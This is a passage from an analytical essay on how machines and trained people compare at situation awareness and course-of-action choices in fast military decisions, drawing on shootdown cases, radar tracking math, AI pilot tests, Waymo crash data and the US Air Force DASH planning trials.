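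| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Shooting down a sea-skimming missile seems to belong in the top left of the table, because the aim is clear and the radar provides good data on the missile's speed and path. An aircraft that might be an airliner belongs somewhere on the right, because the crew has little evidence of what the pilot intends.

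This concession matters when time is short. A captain could settle on a threshold of 89% before a patrol, and a machine could apply it in a fraction of a second. With 22 seconds to fire, he has little chance to weigh lives again, so his most careful judgment may be the one he made before the patrol. But he would have to foresee what might matter, and a formula with two costs doesn't account for a pilot who is trying to defect or a ceasefire that began an hour ago.

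The argument depends on how often people can foresee enough, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that to be rare in war. The economic theory behind their argument is less one-sided. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a decision-maker who must spend effort working out the payoff in each possible situation. When there are very many situations, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it makes automatic decisions possible.

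A machine might also learn to predict the judgment itself. If it had seen enough of a captain's decisions, it could estimate what he would want in a case he had never considered. The decision would still reflect his values, but he wouldn't need to be there. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore gives a good reason for people to set the aims of a military force, but it doesn't establish that a person has to make each decision.

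Setting the aims may also give people less control than it seems to. An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions because modern operations are so fast and complex, but warns that commanders could find themselves carrying out brilliant strategies they can't understand. Such a commander couldn't easily tell whether a plan served the aims he had set. Johnson has a related worry about software that chooses what information to show, since people can't consider facts it leaves out.

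### War is unpredictable

Johnson also argues that nobody can predict a war from general laws, because small causes can have very large effects and the enemy reacts to whatever a commander does. He concludes that machines can't predict or control the outcome, whereas people's experience, emotion, culture and luck give them "a sporting chance" of making sound political and ethical judgments.

The first half of this is plausible, but much of the unpredictability affects people just as much. In some systems, small errors in measurement grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error starts at e and doubles every T days, it stays below a tolerable size E for this long:

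T × log₂(E/e) days

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measurements eight times as precise extend its useful range by only six days, whether a person or a computer makes the forecast. The weather behaves somewhat like this. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, despite good instruments and well-understood physics.

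Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy wins a third of the rounds in the long run. Real opponents have habits, and a player who learns them, whether human or machine, can do better. Probasco and colleagues infer from this kind of uncertainty that humans must still exercise judgment in battle, but this follows only if people cope with the uncertainty better than machines do.

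Hunter and Bowen rely on a more abstract limit called undecidability, which they consider the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A question is undecidable if no step-by-step method can answer it correctly in every case. One of their sources, *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill and colleagues, 2019), shows how to arrange the cards in a trading card game so that play carries out the steps of a computer program, and who wins depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. So no method can always tell who will win the card game, even though the players in this arrangement have no real choices left and nothing is random or hidden.

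Turing's proof applies equally to a person following a method with pencil and paper. To exempt human commanders, someone would have to show that intuition can do what no computation can, and the card game provides no evidence of that. A commander also only needs to do better than the enemy, usually over a limited period, rather than have a method that works in every possible case. When every move in a game is forced, anyone can find out whether a player wins within the next hundred turns by playing them out.

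The time limit also makes prediction easier in war. A missile 20 seconds from a ship can only do what its engine and fins allow, so its path is fairly predictable, unlike the course of a campaign. Probasco and colleagues accept this distinction and are much less wary of predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Unpredictability is therefore a weak reason for keeping people in charge of the fastest decisions.

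A better argument is that people adapt more quickly when an enemy changes its behaviour. A trained model doesn't necessarily learn from surprises, and it may need new data before it can cope with them. Probasco and colleagues note that models for predicting shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An opponent can cause this kind of failure deliberately. Hunter and Bowen cite the amateur Kellin Pelrine, who in 2023 beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat that the program failed to detect but human players can usually see. However, Pelrine had learned the tactic from researchers who had used another computer program to find it.

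People miss changes as well. CEPA's article on the fall of Mosul in 2014 blames bad data. The Iraqi army's rolls included "ghost soldiers", who gave up half their pay in return for not reporting for duty, and US commanders expected the army to repel a few thousand attackers. The article offers this as a case where AI would have failed, but experienced people who were free to doubt the figures also failed.

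### Awareness is a state of mind

A much shorter argument is that awareness is a state of mind and machines have no minds, so they can't have situation awareness, and any decision that requires it must fall to a person. This argument doesn't depend on how well machines perform. Few writers state it this directly, though Goldfarb and Lindsay come close in their Brookings essay when they write that machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter.

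The argument works only if "situation awareness" means the same thing throughout. If it means a conscious state, machines may well lack it, but someone still has to show that deciding well requires consciousness. If it means having the right information and drawing the right conclusions from it, a decision clearly requires it, but the definition no longer rules machines out. A navy that found a machine better than people at identifying aircraft could agree that the machine wasn't aware of anything and still use it.

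In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues attribute awareness to the whole system of people and equipment, not just to individual people. Each part holds some of the information, and the system works well if the information reaches the person or machine that needs it in time. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins described an example in 1995. Before landing, airline pilots set small movable markers around the airspeed dial so that they can compare the needle with the markers instead of having to remember the right speeds.

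This account fits the *Vincennes* and Black Hawk shootdowns well, since in both cases part of the system had the correct information and the people who fired did not. A similar idea now appears in work for the US Army. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems both speed up thinking and spread it across a network of people and machines. In a later article, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he wants the military to judge how well people and machines work together and put less emphasis on the model's own reliability.

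The distributed account undermines the argument from definition but gives little support to machines that make decisions. On that account, even a plastic marker on a dial can hold part of a system's awareness, so holding some awareness does not qualify a machine to make decisions such as how to land an aircraft.

### Which premises have aged?

Cummings's evidence from image recognition has weakened over time. Her figure of 15.8% accuracy came from a 2012 program that sorted pictures into about 22,000 categories, and it was already five years old when she cited it. In 2019 she relied more on evidence that programs misidentified vehicles in odd positions, such as a school bus on its side, and this held up for longer. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of objects in such poses, including many that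 image-recognition networks got wrong. They recognised 88.4% when they saw the picture for 150 milliseconds and 69.8% at 40 milliseconds, where their mistakes followed a different pattern from the networks' mistakes. Even a rushed crew has far longer than 150 milliseconds, so time pressure alone wouldn't remove this human advantage. But the pictures showed everyday objects, which are much easier to make out than a distant helicopter seen from a fast jet.

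In 2025 Cummings restated her case against language models and similar systems. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, which succeeded in only about 12% of attempts at one set of planning tasks. She chose GPT-4 because it was the latest model with many published studies of its reasoning, and she excludes studies that have not appeared in a journal or conference. This rule is cautious, but the field moves so fast that her evidence necessarily describes older models.

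Newer models handle some unfamiliar problems very well. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results are hard to reconcile with the general claim that machines can't go beyond their training data. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute still argues that generative AI is unlikely to solve tasks outside its training data and so may fail in the fog of war.

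Her conclusion about war could still be right. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a proof can be checked. Someone looking at the baby milk factory had neither advantage, and the Iraqis may have been trying to mislead them. Machines' success in mathematics therefore refutes the broad premise that they can't reason about anything new, but it doesn't show how well they reason when facts are missing and someone is lying. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) calls for physical test ranges to find out, because developers who rely only on simulation may miss failures that appear in the real world.

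Other premises will hold however good machines become. Someone has to decide how many passengers' lives a sailor's life is worth, and an opponent who acts at random will stay unpredictable. But people can make that decision before the aircraft appears, and the unpredictability is as much a problem for the captain as for the computer.

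## How well do machines perceive, understand and predict a fast-moving situation?

Machines have handled part of situation awareness on warships and aircraft for decades. Engineers call this data fusion, which means combining sensor readings to estimate what is out there and what it is doing. Their standard model has levels that roughly match Endsley's, so machines can be assessed at each one.

### The levels of data fusion

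The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department group, drew up the model in the 1980s. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) traces how it has changed since. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg) sets out a version with five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

| JDL level | The machine's task | Example | Endsley's level |
|---|---|---|---|
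| 0: signals | Separate real signals from noise | An echo stands out from the waves | Perception |
| 1: objects | Track and classify each object | A large aircraft is 10 km away and climbing | Perception |
| 2: situations | Work out how objects relate to each other | The aircraft is following an airline route | Comprehension |
| 3: impact | Predict what will happen, including the effects of one's own actions | It will pass overhead in a minute unless warned off | Projection |
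| 4: own system | Manage the sensors and the fusion process | The radar should check this aircraft more often | No direct match |

Endsley's levels of situation awareness only loosely match what machines do. To follow an aircraft from one radar sweep to the next, a computer has to predict where the aircraft will be, so it already does a little projection at level 1. In the model, people project from what they have understood, but a machine can be very good at predicting movement without any estimate of its purpose.

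Steinberg stresses that nobody can work out a situation from a list of separate objects, however accurate, because the list leaves out how the objects are related. For example, perfect tracks of the two F-15s and two Black Hawks over Iraq would not have revealed that they were on the same side. Sensors can't observe most relationships directly, so software has to infer them. A fire-control radar near some missile launchers, for instance, suggests an air-defence battery.

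Steinberg also divides a threat into capability, opportunity and intent. Radar can help with the first two, but intent often depends on politics and psychology, which have no physical signature. Unlike Hunter and Bowen, he treats abduction as an engineering task in which software generates several explanations of the evidence, scores them and keeps the best. Generating the right explanation is difficult because the relevant evidence could come from anywhere and the enemy may have planted some of it.

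### One update of a radar track

Suppose a radar is following a civil aircraft. From earlier sweeps, the computer predicts that the aircraft is now 10,000 metres away, with a variance of 400. Variance is the average squared error, so the prediction is typically off by about 20 metres. The next echo puts the aircraft at 10,060 metres, with a variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 metres. A standard method called the Kalman filter combines the two according to how reliable each is:

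gain = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

estimate = 10,000 + 0.8 × (10,060 − 10,000) = 10,048 m

variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80

The gain is how far the filter moves its estimate from the prediction towards the echo, as a fraction of the gap between them. Here the echo is more reliable, so the estimate moves most of the way. Its typical error is about 9 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the echo alone. A computer can repeat this for hundreds of aircraft every few seconds, which no crew could do.

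The same numbers can also help detect an unexpected measurement. If both variances are right, the gap should typically be about 22 metres, the square root of 400 + 100. A gap of 60 metres is 2.7 times as large and should occur in fewer than one update in a hundred. The aircraft may have changed speed, or the echo may have come from something else. Tracking software uses tests like this to decide which echo belongs to which track. The false F-14 report on the *Vincennes* may have begun with a similar error, in which a code was linked to the wrong aircraft.

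The formula calculates the variance from only the two earlier variances, so the result is 80 whatever distance the echo gives. If jamming has made the radar less accurate than its engineers assumed, the filter can produce a track that looks precise but is in the wrong place.

The calculation doesn't show why the aircraft is there. The estimate would be 10,048 metres whether the pilot was flying a scheduled route, avoiding a storm, lost or spying. A radar ten times as precise wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but flight plans, radio calls and knowledge of the usual traffic might.

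### Weapons that already fire automatically

Some armed forces trust machine perception enough to let it trigger weapons. The Phalanx is a ship's gun that entered US Navy service in 1980. In automatic mode, it uses its own radars to find and track fast objects heading for the ship, and fires without anyone approving each target. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, a distance that a missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers in roughly five seconds.

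A weapon can track accurately and still hit the wrong target. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down a US Navy aircraft that was towing a practice target. The gun had locked on to the aircraft instead of the practice target, and an officer had given the order to fire too early. Both crew members survived.

Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, can direct missiles at targets much further away than Phalanx can reach. Its crew can set rules in advance about an object's speed, height, heading and identification signals. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets the rules unless someone stops it. Phalanx and Aegis are both automated systems by Cummings's definition.

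The Patriot, a land-based air-defence system, had a mixed record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two friendly jets, killing three people.

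The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the stored criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, with little outside information because the battery lacked its full communications links. Ten days later another Patriot crew fired at a US Navy Hornet that the system had identified as a ballistic missile.

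In the Tornado case, the radar detected and tracked a real object, but the computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile. Knowledge of the wider situation might have exposed the mistake, because such missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion.

Misclassification was also more likely to do harm because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one in 10,000 of them for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. This overstates the number of false alarms, since many flights never came near a Patriot, but it shows why a classifier that is right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time can still be dangerous.

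Newer software can get outside information to crews faster. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command described a tool that his staff had used since the first day of that year's war with Iran. According to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), it converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and delivers it to cockpits in two to three seconds, which had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. The general said he had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. If he is right, it greatly improved the crews' awareness, but the tool mainly speeds up delivery, and its value depends on the intelligence being correct.

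Software might also detect when its operators have misunderstood something. Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* proposes including a model of the operators in the machine's version of the orient stage, partly to predict when they might make errors. Such a model might have caught the false altitude reports on the *Vincennes*. But this is only a proposal, and such a system could also add false warnings.

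### AI pilots in real aircraft

An enemy pilot is harder to predict than a ballistic missile because the pilot reacts. Developers have trained AI agents, programs that choose their own actions, to fight such opponents. In 2020, one beat an experienced US F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the simulator gave the agent exact information about the other aircraft, so the dogfights did not test its perception.

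Tests in real aircraft have since restored more of that work. The US Air Force uses the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) describes early flights in which its agents fought opponents that existed only in software. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that human operators still locked on to the targets in those tests while the AI flew the aircraft.

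By April 2026 the AI was locking on to targets itself. Over eight flights it completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38, a small training jet, using live data from an infrared sensor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Locking on with live data is an advance in perception, but the testers had chosen the target, so the AI didn't have to work out whether the T-38 was an enemy.

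In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab has tested AI at longer range, where pilots fight with missiles and never see each other. The AI agent, Centaur, came from the German company Helsing and first flew on Saab's Gripen E fighter on 28 May 2025. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that by the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D and signalling to its own pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speeds and angle of approach. A radar aircraft gave both sides extra targeting data and instructions, and in some runs the testers cut off the command data to test how Centaur performed without it.

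Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said that some pilots would still have a chance against such an opponent but that this would "change fast". Saab sells the aircraft, and three flights against one known opponent are a small sample. Still, fights at this range require an agent to anticipate what another pilot will do, so the flights are some evidence that Centaur can project more than simple physics.

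Saab has also developed its own agents. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that one agent controlled a Gripen E autonomously in long-range combat scenarios, and that the agents' training involves millions of simulated flight hours. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026) adds that Saab has flown its agents for about two years and considers them ready for operational use. Simulation gives an agent far more practice than any pilot could get, but it has the same limit as exercises for human crews, and those crews can also draw on experience from outside the exercises.

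The US programme has moved on to flying standard F-16s, in which the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced the first of these flights in July but acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far anyone could trust it in the confusion of modern war.

Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, is more ready to hand over the decision itself. At a July 2026 roundtable, he said the military should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). His conditions were that the military be confident in the result, test that the AI does exactly what its designers intended, and require it to start out better than a person at their best. He also suggested using simulations to find out whether operators' interventions are necessary.

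Kendall based part of his confidence on a flight in an AI-controlled F-16. During a mock fight, the aircraft kept sinking to a minimum height of 10,000 feet, and each time the AI pulled it up and went straight back into the manoeuvre. He judged the AI at least as good at this as the best pilots, and likely to beat one who was tired or inexperienced. His other example was a rifle range where targets pop up and the shooter has to decide whether to fire. He could easily imagine AI doing this perfectly.

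His principle is reasonable if the comparison is fair, but neither example tests the hard part of deciding whom to kill. Holding a minimum height is a skill, the lowest level on Cummings's scale, and on a rifle range someone has already decided which targets count as enemies. The Black Hawk encounter would be a better test. An agent would have to identify two slow helicopters from unreliable identification signals and a few seconds' view. To pass, it would have to hold fire without also letting real Iraqi helicopters go.

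### Driverless cars

The largest public record of machine awareness comes from driverless cars, especially the taxis run by the US company Waymo. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), and a range of roughly 500 metres. The software has to detect and classify other road users and forecast where they will go.

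The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that human drivers would probably have had to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

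The advantage varied by city. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent crash reporting may partly explain the San Francisco figure. In Austin, the rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

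Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. People often cause such crashes by looking away or noticing too late, so a machine that never stops watching should do best here. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Drivers at junctions have to anticipate what others will do, so the junction result suggests that the cars are good at short-range projection in ordinary traffic. Waymo's own researchers led the study, but the insurance institute's results are consistent with its findings.

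*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general. The car's equipment might explain some of the gap, but newer safety features don't seem to explain much of it, because claims were still 90% less frequent than for people driving the latest cars. Crash rates measure performance, though, and a car can avoid crashes by driving cautiously as well as by being more aware.

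Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is about 3 such crashes instead of about 58.

These results come from one company's system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that anyone can download. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving abilities they looked for, and they estimated that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A military buyer therefore can't infer much about a new system from another company's good results.

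Waymo's cars have also had trouble in conditions that would only mildly confuse most people. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars stood blocking traffic until Waymo suspended the service. The company reported that its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

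That autumn, Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded more violations, and in December the company issued a formal recall. A yellow bus with flashing lights is easy to detect, but a driver also has to understand that everyone must wait because children may run into the road. A person who understands this doesn't need a separate rule for each arrangement of bus, lights and lanes.

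A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually stop, which is fairly safe. A warship with 22 seconds to fire at an incoming missile has no similarly safe fallback, because waiting may kill the crew.

### Putting awareness questions to AI models

Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose AI models with questions about situations, much as SAGAT does with people. In AI safety, however, "situational awareness" often means a model's knowledge of itself, such as whether someone is testing it. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) mostly uses the term in that sense, but also describes SA-Bench, a 2024 test of perception, comprehension and projection in language models.

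A newer test, *SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), measures skills closer to those a soldier or a drone would need. Volunteers wearing camera glasses recorded 786 short videos as they moved around places such as courtyards, car parks and classrooms. The test's 2,071 multiple-choice questions cover the wearer's position and surroundings, including the shape of the route and how to get back to the start.

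The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered 53.9% correctly. Two graduate students got 91.6%, and random guessing would have scored 27.5%.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the start or end point relative to the wearer? | 41% | 89% |
| Where in the area is the wearer? | 49% | 94% |
| What shape was the route? | 65% | 98% |
| What has changed in the scene? | 66% | 89% |
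| Is a particular action physically possible here? | 71% | 79% |

The models often confused a turn of the wearer's head with movement through space, and they did worse on more complicated routes. The comparison favoured people somewhat, since the students had unlimited time and full videos while most models saw two frames per second. Li and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. But greater general ability may not be enough, because the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46%.

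A fighter or a warship gets its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, so it doesn't need to work it out from video. A model's weakness at this task matters more for a small drone whose satellite signal the enemy has jammed, or for any plan that relies on a general-purpose model to describe live video. With the right sensors, a Kalman filter would track the camera's position better than such a model, though it can't describe the scene.

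### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Machines are better than people at detecting and tracking objects that suit their sensors, and at predicting how those objects will move over the next few seconds. They are probably also better at classifying objects, if their designers prepared for those objects and circumstances. They have no comparable record of explaining why an aircraft is where it is, and the Patriot and school bus failures suggest that comprehension is still a weakness. AI pilots seem strong at predicting an opponent's choices in duels with a known enemy, but nearly untested in more complex situations.

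How much this matters depends on how often the unfamiliar comes up. Suppose people make errors at the same rate everywhere, while a machine makes a third as many as people in familiar situations and ten times as many in unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of situations that are unfamiliar, the machine does better overall when:

(1 − u)/3 + 10u < 1

This holds as long as u is below about 7%. The one-third figure is close to the insurance institute's result for Waymo, but the ten is made up, and nobody has a reliable figure for war.

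On city streets u is small, and it shrinks as engineers fix each failure they find. In war the enemy can raise it deliberately, as Kellin Pelrine did when he beat the Go program. A trick that works against one aircraft or ship may work against every other one that runs the same software, until someone fixes the flaw. Human crews also share training and habits, but they don't all make the same mistake.

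## Can a machine choose the course of action as well as trained people?

A machine that identified every aircraft correctly would still have to choose what to do about each one. When the only options are to act or to hold back, it should act if the probability of a real threat exceeds C1/(C1 + C2), where C1 is the harm from acting when there is no threat and C2 is the harm from holding back when there is one. The captain's 89% threshold was calculated with the same rule.

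### Who sets the costs?

Suppose a ship's software estimates a 50% probability that an aircraft is attacking. If wrongly firing does 9 units of harm and wrongly holding fire does 1, the crew should fire only when the probability of an attack is above 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so they should hold fire. If the two harms are swapped, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the crew should fire on the same evidence.

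Rough judgments of how bad each error would be are often good enough. Under the formula, the machine should act when the odds of a real threat, p/(1 − p), exceed C1/C2. One officer might think a mistaken shot is 5 times as bad as a missed attack, and another might think it is 50 times as bad. At a probability of 99% the odds are 99 to 1, so both would fire. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, so only the first would. Probability estimates closer to 0% or 100% leave fewer cases in which the exact ratio matters, but only if those estimates are accurate. If 80% of the aircraft that the software rates at 95% are really attacking, a machine with a threshold of 0.9 will fire at aircraft it should leave alone.

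Crews can often wait and look again. Suppose the loss is 9 for wrongly firing and 1 for wrongly holding fire, and the contact is 50% likely to be hostile. The better immediate choice is to hold fire, with an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A second look that settled the question would remove that loss, so it is worth taking if the expected loss from the delay is less than 0.5. Delay would have done almost no harm for the F-15 pilots over Iraq, but a crew with 22 seconds to stop a missile could lose the ship by waiting.

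Governments and senior commanders already set these costs in advance, in words instead of numbers, through rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force. After the attack on the *Stark*, the United States told its captains that they didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. This in effect lowered the firing threshold for every US ship in the area, including the *Vincennes* 14 months later.

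A machine could apply such a decision consistently, but someone would first have to turn the words into numbers or examples. They would also need different numbers for different places, because the right ratio under a busy air route differs from the one over empty sea. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that people can foresee enough of this in war.

Most military choices also involve far more than two options. Someone planning an airstrike has to choose the aircraft, route, weapons, fuel and jamming. Nobody can compare every combination, so whoever draws up the shortlist makes much of the choice.

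### The DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how well software can choose a course of action. Software teams build planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during an operation, and the Air Force compares the results with those of people working unaided.

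In DASH 1, the tools had to work out which actions towards an object were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. What is possible is a question of fact, but what is permissible depends on rules people have written, and what is desirable depends on what the commander wants. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the tools cut average decision time to a seventh and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. Because the unaided scenario came first, practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

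In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 was about choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

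Major General Robert Claude, who was part of the team behind the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon that did not account for cloud. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better, but thought people would have to check the plans and decide "for the foreseeable future".

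Claude's warning is compatible with the official claim about accuracy, because people's plans may have failed just as often. In one case Henley mentions, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. If ten plans each had an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.3¹⁰, or more than 99.999%. But the errors are probably not independent, because software that ignores cloud in one plan may ignore it in all ten. Someone has to know enough about infrared weapons to notice.

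DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with British participants as well as Americans and Canadians. The task was now to produce a whole course of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

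### How fair was the comparison?

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

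People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It contained the commander's intent and tables of weapons, including the probability that each would defeat a given target. Unlike the software, the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. But the company behind the best system had first put all the data, including the tables and the written guidance, into a consistent form that its software could use.

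The result fits poorly with Cummings's view that the advantage shifts from machines to people as problems become less familiar, because these problems were unfamiliar and people did badly. However, most of the information they needed was in the briefing and nobody was trying to deceive them about it, unlike in the case of the Iraqi baby milk factory. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can apply a large amount of new written information faster and more reliably than people under stress, but much weaker evidence about situations where information is missing or false.

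The comparison also set the best machine against people in general. Seven teams took part, and picking the best of seven scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If all seven systems had a true rate of 80% viable plans and the Air Force tested each on 20 plans, the top score would still average about 91%. Luck of this kind could explain perhaps ten percentage points of the gap between the best system and the people, but not all 49. A military can also buy the best system and ignore the others, so its score is relevant as long as it holds up on new problems. The fairest human comparison would be an experienced crew working with its usual equipment.

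Weather was missing from much of the simulation, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Cloud was Claude's example of what the software had missed in DASH 2, so the high score in DASH 3 doesn't show that the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

### What counts as a viable plan?

Henley doesn't define "viable" in her account of DASH 3. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and it has an interest in the tools' success. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation. She may have been using a weaker tool than the winning one, or the graders may have counted a plan as viable if a competent officer could make it work, even if it wouldn't work as written.

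Plans that seem good to a reviewer can fail in a detailed simulation. *IFPV* (2026) compares how a language model, human experts and a detailed simulation ranked seven machine-written plans. The plan that the model ranked fourth failed in the simulation with severe losses, while another that it ranked low worked. The experts came closer to the simulation's results, but they too preferred another plan to the one that performed best overall. So even a fair panel of officers might have approved some plans in DASH 3 that would have failed in a simulation.

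A simulation isn't a perfect standard either, because it contains only what its designers knew how to include. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI versions of commanders and operators might help.

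Researchers have begun to score plans more explicitly. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a language model applies criteria that experts wrote in advance, including some for legal compliance. *MA-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier research on language models in the military looked more at behaviour, such as escalation in simulated crises, than at competence in planning. Its own score weights errors by severity, and some errors act as a veto. A single percentage like 97% doesn't show how serious the errors are. A commander might accept the other 3% of plans if they merely waste fuel, but not if they send aircraft to bomb the wrong building.

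### Putting the steps together

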